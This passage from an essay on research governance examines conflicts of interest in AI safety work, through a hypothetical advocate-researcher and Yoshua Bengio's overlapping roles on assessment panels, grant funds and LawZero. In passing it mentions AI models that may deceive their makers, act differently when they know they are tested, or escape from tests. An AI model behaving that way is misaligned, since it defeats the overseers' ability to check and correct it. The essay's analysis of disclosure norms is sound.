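Finally, suppose the charity gives her nothing, but she owns $3,000 of shares in a private company whose safety tools developers would probably buy if the bill passed. Under the Public Health Service's rules, shares in a private company count whatever their value if they relate to her university work. If the company were listed on a stock exchange, $3,000 of shares would count only if she also received more than $2,000 from it in a year. NeurIPS and Nature would expect her to declare shares related to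 the paper. Cambridge could ask her to sell them or place them in a trust. The University of California's rule on outside activities would apply only if she had also helped to found or run the company. Selling the shares would remove this conflict, but she would still sit on the board. Dan Hendrycks tried to remove a conflict of this kind by giving up his stake in Gray Swan.

Hale's seat could influence her paper as much in the original example as in any of these variations, but the variations involve payments or shares, whose value a university can check against a threshold.

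### Should scientists declare non-financial interests?

In 2018, Miriam Wiersma, Ian Kerridge and Wendy Lipworth argued for declaring non-financial interests in medicine, warning that ignoring interests just because they are harder to measure is dangerous. The same year, John Ioannidis and John Trepanowski proposed that nutrition researchers should disclose their advocacy work and even any strict diet they follow. If a researcher finds that meat is harmful, readers would probably want to know that the researcher is vegan, even though the research may be excellent.

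Hale has a similar interest. She has told friends, colleagues and perhaps a television audience that AI models may deceive their makers. If her experiment had found no difference between models with information that they were being tested and models without it, she might have repeated it with a different test, whereas a researcher with no public position might have accepted the first result.

Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy argued against counting researchers' beliefs as conflicts of interest in a 2016 article, *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*. Nobody can do research without beliefs, experiences and ambitions. If every belief counts as a conflict, the term no longer distinguishes a scientist paid by a drug company from a scientist with opinions. They also worried that committees could use such a broad definition to exclude people because of who they are or what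 they have lived through. Under that definition, an AI panel could call everyone who worries about extinction conflicted and fill its seats with people who don't, even though they also have opinions.

Opponents of a register of scientists' beliefs also fear personal attacks. The Stanford Review counted marriages, former relationships and forum accounts when it investigated effective altruists, and a register would make such an article easier to write. But the newspaper wrote its article without one, and it would have had less to expose if scientists had already declared their roles.

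Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make an adviser's advice more biased. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, participants guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. These advisers recommended higher values when participants knew about the incentive than when they did not, perhaps because they felt freer to exaggerate once participants had been warned. The incentive was financial, so the result may not apply to an unpaid adviser who believes in her cause.

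The best compromise is to ask authors about their roles, not their beliefs. A role has a name and a date, so other people can check it. Hale's paper probably makes her opinion about extinction obvious, but it doesn't show that she holds a seat. Journals could ask every author to list positions, paid or unpaid, in organisations that campaign on the subject of the paper. The same rule would apply to a sceptic who advised a group campaigning against AI laws. Authors would not have to disclose their votes or private worries, and they would disclose a marriage only if their partner had a financial interest or worked for the organisation.

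This rule would still miss a scientist who campaigns every week without joining an organisation. One of CSER's less worried advisers, however, would have to declare a board seat, so readers might think the adviser had the stronger interest. Requiring authors to declare recent public campaigning on the same policy would help, although they would have to decide whether signing one open letter counted.

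### A proposed code for AI safety research

Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes a code of eight principles in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Three of them bear on advocacy. The second includes a duty to disclose all funding, "relevant conflicts" and any access to models or data that other researchers lack. It does not settle whether an unpaid seat is a relevant conflict. The third requires researchers to match the strength of each claim to the evidence.

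The paper describes the eighth principle in two ways. In one version, researchers should keep speculation apart from fact. In the other, which appears in the guide for scoring papers, they should explain what a finding does and does not imply, how decision-makers may rely on it and what should make them reconsider. Hale might write that the models behaved better in her tests, but that her results do not show how often such models cause harm or whether licences would prevent it. If the charity then cited her paper as proof that the country needed licences, the senator's assistant could see that the charity had claimed more than she had. Her explanation would probably help him more than knowing about her seat, because it concerns the argument he has to judge.

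The code sets stricter requirements for claims with greater consequences. Researchers doing early, exploratory work need only label their guesses, keep a record of uncertainties and disclose conflicts. Claims used to justify government decisions must normally meet all eight principles, including a check by an independent team. Hale's paper could therefore start as ordinary research and face the strictest requirements once the charity had cited it in support of the bill. She would have no control over this, and it is unclear who would pay for the independent check.

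Navaie tested the scoring guide on eight influential papers, giving each 0, 1 or 2 points on every principle. All eight scored 0 on the second principle and 1 on the eighth. The second principle covers reporting failed experiments and correcting errors as well as disclosing interests, so the zeros do not mean that the authors hid their interests. The sample was small and not random, and a second person scored only three of the papers.

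The paper names no conference, journal, funder or laboratory that has adopted the code, and describes it as a proposal, "not a validated intervention". Navaie doubts that laboratories will adopt it individually, because the checks would slow them down but not their rivals. He suggests that conferences could require it for important safety claims, and that funders could reserve 5–10% of their safety budgets for teams that try to refute well-known results. Regulators could also build parts of it into their own rules. A conference could deal with Hale's case without adopting the whole code. NeurIPS already prints authors' financial interests in the final version of a paper, and could ask them to list unpaid roles there too.

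## One scientist as assessor, grant-holder and campaigner: Yoshua Bengio

Yoshua Bengio has more overlapping roles than Professor Hale, who had one unpaid seat and one paper. Bengio has led two international assessments of AI, runs a non-profit that aims to make AI safer, advises the British fund that gave the non-profit a grant, and campaigns for new rules. Both assessments summarise evidence for governments and leave the choice of policy to them. Because his roles are public, his case is a good test of whether disclosure is enough and whether institutions can keep one person's roles separate.

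### His posts and their dates

In *One Expert, Many Seats*, Kahl (2026) lists most of these posts and asks who checks how they affect one another. He puts his questions to the institutions and does not accuse Bengio of misconduct.

| Dates | Post | What the post allows him to do |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Adviser to the Canadian government, now also chairing the group that advises the Canadian AI Safety Institute | Advise ministers and officials |
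| 2024 to 31 March 2026 (end of last documented term) | Chair of the International AI Safety Report | Settle its scope, choose its writers and senior advisers, manage the drafting |
| Since 2025 | Founder and co-president of LawZero | Run the organisation and lead its research |
| Since July 2025 (still listed in February 2026) | Expert adviser to the UK's Alignment Project | Help to guide the fund's research focus |
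| Since February 2026, as co-chair from 3 March 2026 | UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Lead 40 experts and help to write their procedures |
| Listed in November 2026 | Member of the EU AI Act's scientific panel | Advise the officials who enforce the Act |

Bengio also founded Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. His biography in the United Nations' *Panel Members* mentions Mila and LawZero but not the Alignment Project.

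Bengio's role at LawZero is the one most likely to affect how he judges technical evidence. Its main project, Scientist AI, keeps track of where web data comes from and how far to trust it, so that a model can tell facts from opinions. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, communicating in ordinary language that people can inspect. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception or hidden aims. LawZero would find it easier to raise money if an official assessment judged this the most promising route to safe AI, and harder if it judged such systems too weak to be useful.

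The Guardian reported in June 2025 that LawZero had about $30 million and that its backers included FLI, Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy co-founded by a former head of Google. The C$300 million that Canada and Germany have since promised would make governments LawZero's main source of money.

### Campaigning while leading an assessment

The International AI Safety Report, which governments agreed to support at the Bletchley summit in 2023, does not recommend policies. The UN panel has a similar mandate to provide "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive analysis" and will not set rules, according to the UN's FAQ on the panel.

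Bengio has recommended policies throughout his work as an assessor. In May 2024, within days of the report's interim edition, *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, with Bengio as first author. The paper urged companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to be ready to license exceptionally capable systems or halt their development. In October 2025, while still chairing the report, he signed FLI's call for a prohibition on superintelligence. A year later, seven months after the UN panel elected him co-chair, he signed the scientists' letter asking for an international body to oversee models capable of cyberattacks.

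None of this breaks either mandate, because both limit what the assessments may recommend but leave their leaders free to campaign elsewhere. But the United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027, and that report may well discuss models that escape from tests. Bengio has already told governments what to do about such models. He could easily accept evidence that some escapes were ordinary security failures, since the letter he signed described some of them that way, but evidence that companies had since solved the problem without an international body would be more awkward for him.

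Bengio keeps his roles apart to some extent. He wrote his letter to AI company staff in the first person, which made clear that it was not a UN document. When he spoke as the panel's co-chair in September 2026, he argued for restraint. But someone who reads only a headline may not know which role he was speaking in.

UN panel members serve "in a personal capacity", which means that they do not represent a government or an employer. A newspaper reader cannot tell from this whether a member who calls for a new law is speaking for the panel.

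The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has already had this problem. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC and noted that critics had accused its leaders of advocating particular climate policies. It warned that advocacy could only hurt the IPCC's credibility. That may be right, but it can't be confirmed from the experiments with Dr Wilson, because he did not lead an assessment body.

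### The contracts with Mila

In August 2024 the British government agreed a £200,000 contract with Mila for the first full report and its interim edition, which had come out three months earlier. The contract notice, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (DESNZ and DSIT Group Commercial, 2024), lists price as the criterion for choosing a supplier but records only one bid. Officials explained in the notice that, for technical reasons, only Mila could supply the services.

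In *International Resource* (2025), a notice dated 23 April 2025, officials at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said they intended to award Mila the next contract, for £720,000, without a competition. The money would pay for writers, designers, proofreaders and other staff, and the notice lists no fee for Bengio. Officials argued that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio, whom a minister had appointed chair, and that contracting them through Mila would create a direct link to him. They also noted that he had tailored Mila to complement his own research. The department confirmed the award on 19 May.

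Officials gave Bengio's link to Mila as their first reason for the award, although a personal link between a supplier and the person directing the work is usually a reason for caution. They had a practical case, since a chair who answers for a report needs to be able to correct its writers, and Mila had already helped to produce the first report. But the arrangement also gave Bengio power over the writers, because he could choose them and the institute he founded would employ or pay them. A young researcher who thought a draft exaggerated the danger of extinction might have hesitated to tell him.

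The department confirmed in the notice, with the single word "Yes", that it had prepared a conflicts assessment, as the Procurement Act 2023 requires. According to Kahl, someone asked in the House of Lords whether the government would publish the assessment or a summary of it. A minister replied that the Act requires only confirmation that the assessment took place, and did not say whether a summary would follow. The notice does not show whether officials examined Bengio's position at Mila closely and found a sensible way to manage it, or considered only whether any civil servant stood to gain.

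### The grant to LawZero

The Alignment Project funds research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that studies and tests advanced AI, leads it. Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) quotes the launch announcement, which named Bengio as one of the advisers. By February 2026 the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects, including Scientist AI, which Bengio leads at LawZero.

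Kahl reports that a question in the House of Lords in October 2026 covered the size of LawZero's grant, the advisers' part in funding decisions, the interests they had declared and any arrangements for recusal (withdrawing from decisions in which they had an interest). The government answered that LawZero would receive up to £697,756 over 21 months for staff and overheads, and that the advisory board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". The grant goes to LawZero, not to Bengio personally. The answer did not mention declarations or recusal, though there may have been some.

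The fund's published procedure supports the government's statement about decisions. Research sponsors at the AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed the first applications and helped 101 shortlisted teams to improve their proposals. A separate panel then assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the final choice. AISI told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. It also ruled out spending grants on lobbying. Fewer than one in 13 of the more than 800 applications succeeded.

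However, AISI's website states that the advisers "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund. An adviser who does this can affect who wins grants without seeing an application. Suppose an adviser persuades a £10 million fund to reserve £3 million for AI systems that have no goals of their own. If only four laboratories work on such systems and one is his, his laboratory has an excellent chance of a grant, even if he leaves the room before anyone discusses its proposal.

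There is no public evidence that Bengio did anything like this. One of the fund's two priority questions was how to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions. Scientist AI fits that question well, but so does much other alignment research. He may also have joined too late to influence the first round. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applications opened on 30 July 2025, the day the fund launched. Kahl points out that the advisers could have shaped that call only if AISI had consulted them beforehand. AISI could clear this up by publishing the dates on which it consulted them.

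AISI was well placed to notice the overlap, because it also hosted the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired. Between July 2025 and March 2026, it supported the report, named him as an adviser to its research fund and awarded his non-profit a grant from that fund. Kahl reasonably accepts that no British department can audit appointments made by the UN or Canada, but AISI could have found this overlap just by comparing its own records.

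AI companies also contribute to the fund. Anthropic is a backer, and OpenAI gave about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* states that the company's money does not influence the selection process. This is plausible for the first round, since AISI announced OpenAI's contribution along with the winners. AISI did not say in that announcement whose money went to LawZero. It is hard to argue that the grant has made Bengio less critical of the companies, because he has since asked their staff to resign.

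The C$300 million promised by Canada and Germany is roughly 200 times the British grant. Bengio has advised the Canadian government since 2019, and the institute he helps to advise there also backs the Alignment Project. Canada is therefore a better place than Britain to start examining how Bengio's public roles and LawZero's income affect each other, although governments often fund scientists who advise them, usually because they think highly of the scientists' work.

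### What UN panel members must disclose

Members of the UN panel must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict, according to the UN's FAQ. Bengio's post at LawZero clearly counts, but it is unclear from the FAQ whether years of public campaigning count too. Kahl adds that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on safeguards, including recusal, where necessary. The UN should therefore have a list of Bengio's interests, and may have agreed with him when he must step aside.

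It is less clear who will enforce such an agreement. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, explains that governments could not agree on detailed rules for the panel and left its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to write and apply the procedures. By contrast, a plenary of all member states decides the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy. Bengio may therefore help to write and enforce rules that apply to himself. He could recuse himself when his own interests came up, but at most four colleagues would then judge the person who leads them.

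A week after the panel released its preliminary report in July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not established its independence. It had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but had not published the amounts, any conditions or its members' declarations. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence of capture. They also criticised the panel for relying heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do, even though it had warned about developers assessing their own systems.

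Their criticism of the report's priorities comes closest to Bengio. They thought the report gave frontier AI and catastrophic risk more attention than the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause, and that these priorities resembled the research agendas of some of the panel's best-known members. They named nobody and said they did not doubt these members' integrity. They objected that readers could not tell whether the panel had chosen these subjects because it judged them most important or because its members study them.

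They made five proposals, the first three to the panel and the others to UN member states and officials:

1. Publish how the panel assesses evidence, chooses its priorities and reaches decisions when members disagree.
2. Publish meeting summaries, the evidence it receives and its replies to comments from experts.
3. Set out competing views where there is no consensus, and state how strong the evidence for each one is.
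4. Publish every member's interests and every donor's contribution and conditions, and create a standing committee with rules on recusal and attention to balance in author teams.
5. Pay for the panel from pooled or ring-fenced contributions, and separate its scientific work from its secretariat, which is based in a UN office with policy aims of its own.

According to the UN's FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work and the UN does not review or approve its findings, which partly addresses the last proposal. The fourth proposal would do the most to address Bengio's position, because someone other than the co-chairs would decide when he should step aside.

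Tucker and colleagues disclosed that Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. The editor added that Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network. These disclosures took only a few sentences and let readers judge whether the connections matter.

Governments worried more about industry when they designed the panel. In *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative recommended allowing up to three experts with industry ties in each of the panel's working groups. Oweke counts four panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies, and the UN's biographies list members from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. A limit on industry ties that counted only employers would not affect Bengio, who works for a university and a non-profit.

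In September 2026, Ahmed alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (2026) that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies. The word "conflicts" in the headline does not by itself show that anyone broke a rule, because the UN could use it for interests that members had declared and officials had handled.

### How three older bodies handle declarations

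Tucker and colleagues compare the disclosure systems of three bodies. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization (WHO) discloses experts' interests around its meetings and reports. The IPCC collects confidential declarations, and a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues think the UN panel should publish itemised declarations, as the EMA does.

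The EMA looks mainly for connections with drug companies. It asks about shares, consulting work and company grants to an expert's institution. A similar form for AI would include money that an AI company gave to LawZero, even though none of it went to Bengio personally. The EMA also restricts its committee chairs more tightly than ordinary members. But a form designed to find industry ties would reveal little about campaigning.

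The WHO's form includes a question about campaigning. Experts must say whether they have held any position, paid or unpaid, in which they represented interests or defended a position on the subject under discussion. Bengio would probably have to answer yes because of LawZero. The question would also have covered Professor Hale's seat if she had spoken for the charity.

The IPCC's policy, adopted in 2011 after the InterAcademy Council's review, separates conflicts of interest from bias. Under it, someone who sincerely holds a strong view but does not stand to gain from it personally has no conflict. The IPCC deals with such views by choosing authors who disagree with one another. Bengio's belief that AI could cause extinction would therefore be a reason to appoint some sceptics alongside him. His post at LawZero would need separate treatment, because the organisation could gain or lose from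 an assessment's conclusions.

Confidential forms may encourage people to declare more, since journalists cannot read them, but the public then has to trust the committee. Publishing Bengio's declaration would probably reveal little, because government websites and newspapers already describe his main roles. The public doesn't know how the institutions decided to handle those roles, and a short note explaining this would help more than a long list of interests. The note might say, for example, that he takes no part in drafting passages about LawZero's methods, or that he left a meeting when the Alignment Project's advisers discussed its priorities. Publishing the full declaration would matter more for less famous members, whose outside roles are harder to find.

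### Whether his views shaped the reports

Bengio's defenders can say that few researchers have his standing. The UN describes him as the world's most cited computer scientist, and a government that excluded everyone with a public position on AI risk would lose many of the field's leading researchers, including sceptics such as Yann LeCun. This is a good reason to give him an important post, but a weaker one for giving him several related posts. More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 places on the UN panel. The British government could have kept him as chair of the report and found someone else to advise the Alignment Project.

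His defenders can also point out that he does not write the assessments alone. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report was the work of 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The writers, led by Bengio, had full discretion over the text, so he could not simply have dictated it. At the UN, the other members knew his views when they elected him, and he shares the chair with Maria Ressa, a journalist best known for her work on disinformation and press freedom.

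This protects readers better against false statements than against a poor choice of subjects. Any of dozens of experts can object if a chapter exaggerates how often models deceive people, but they have no chapter to correct if the chair decides that a subject falls outside the report's scope. The British contract notice gave Bengio the final say on scope and the right to choose the writing group.

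The text of the January 2025 report is some evidence that Bengio did not impose his opinions. According to its summary, some experts consider it implausible that people could lose control of AI, others consider it likely, and others consider it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. A campaigner with complete control of the report would be unlikely to describe the risk that way. The report also covers privacy, bias, jobs and the environment, which critics usually accuse existential-risk organisations of ignoring.

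The evidence on the UN panel is more mixed. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* argues that the panel's definition of AI reflects Bengio's concern with existential risk and draws attention away from the people responsible for AI systems. This is an interpretation of the wording and does not establish who wrote it. Ressa also signed the introductory letter that the article criticises.

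Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* describes a UN-facilitated Global AI Fund as the panel's proposed response to the concentration of AI in a few countries and companies. If that description is fair, the panel went further than summarising evidence and may have come close to prescribing policy, but the proposal has little to do with Bengio's campaigns on extinction.

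Even the attention to catastrophic risk that Tucker and colleagues noticed may not have come from Bengio. Frontier models were improving quickly in the first half of 2026, and a panel with a different co-chair might have chosen the same emphasis. The IPCC publishes its drafts, reviewers' comments and authors' replies after it finishes a report. If the UN panel did the same and identified the changes its co-chairs requested, researchers could count how often Bengio asked for a more alarming passage and how often the other authors refused.
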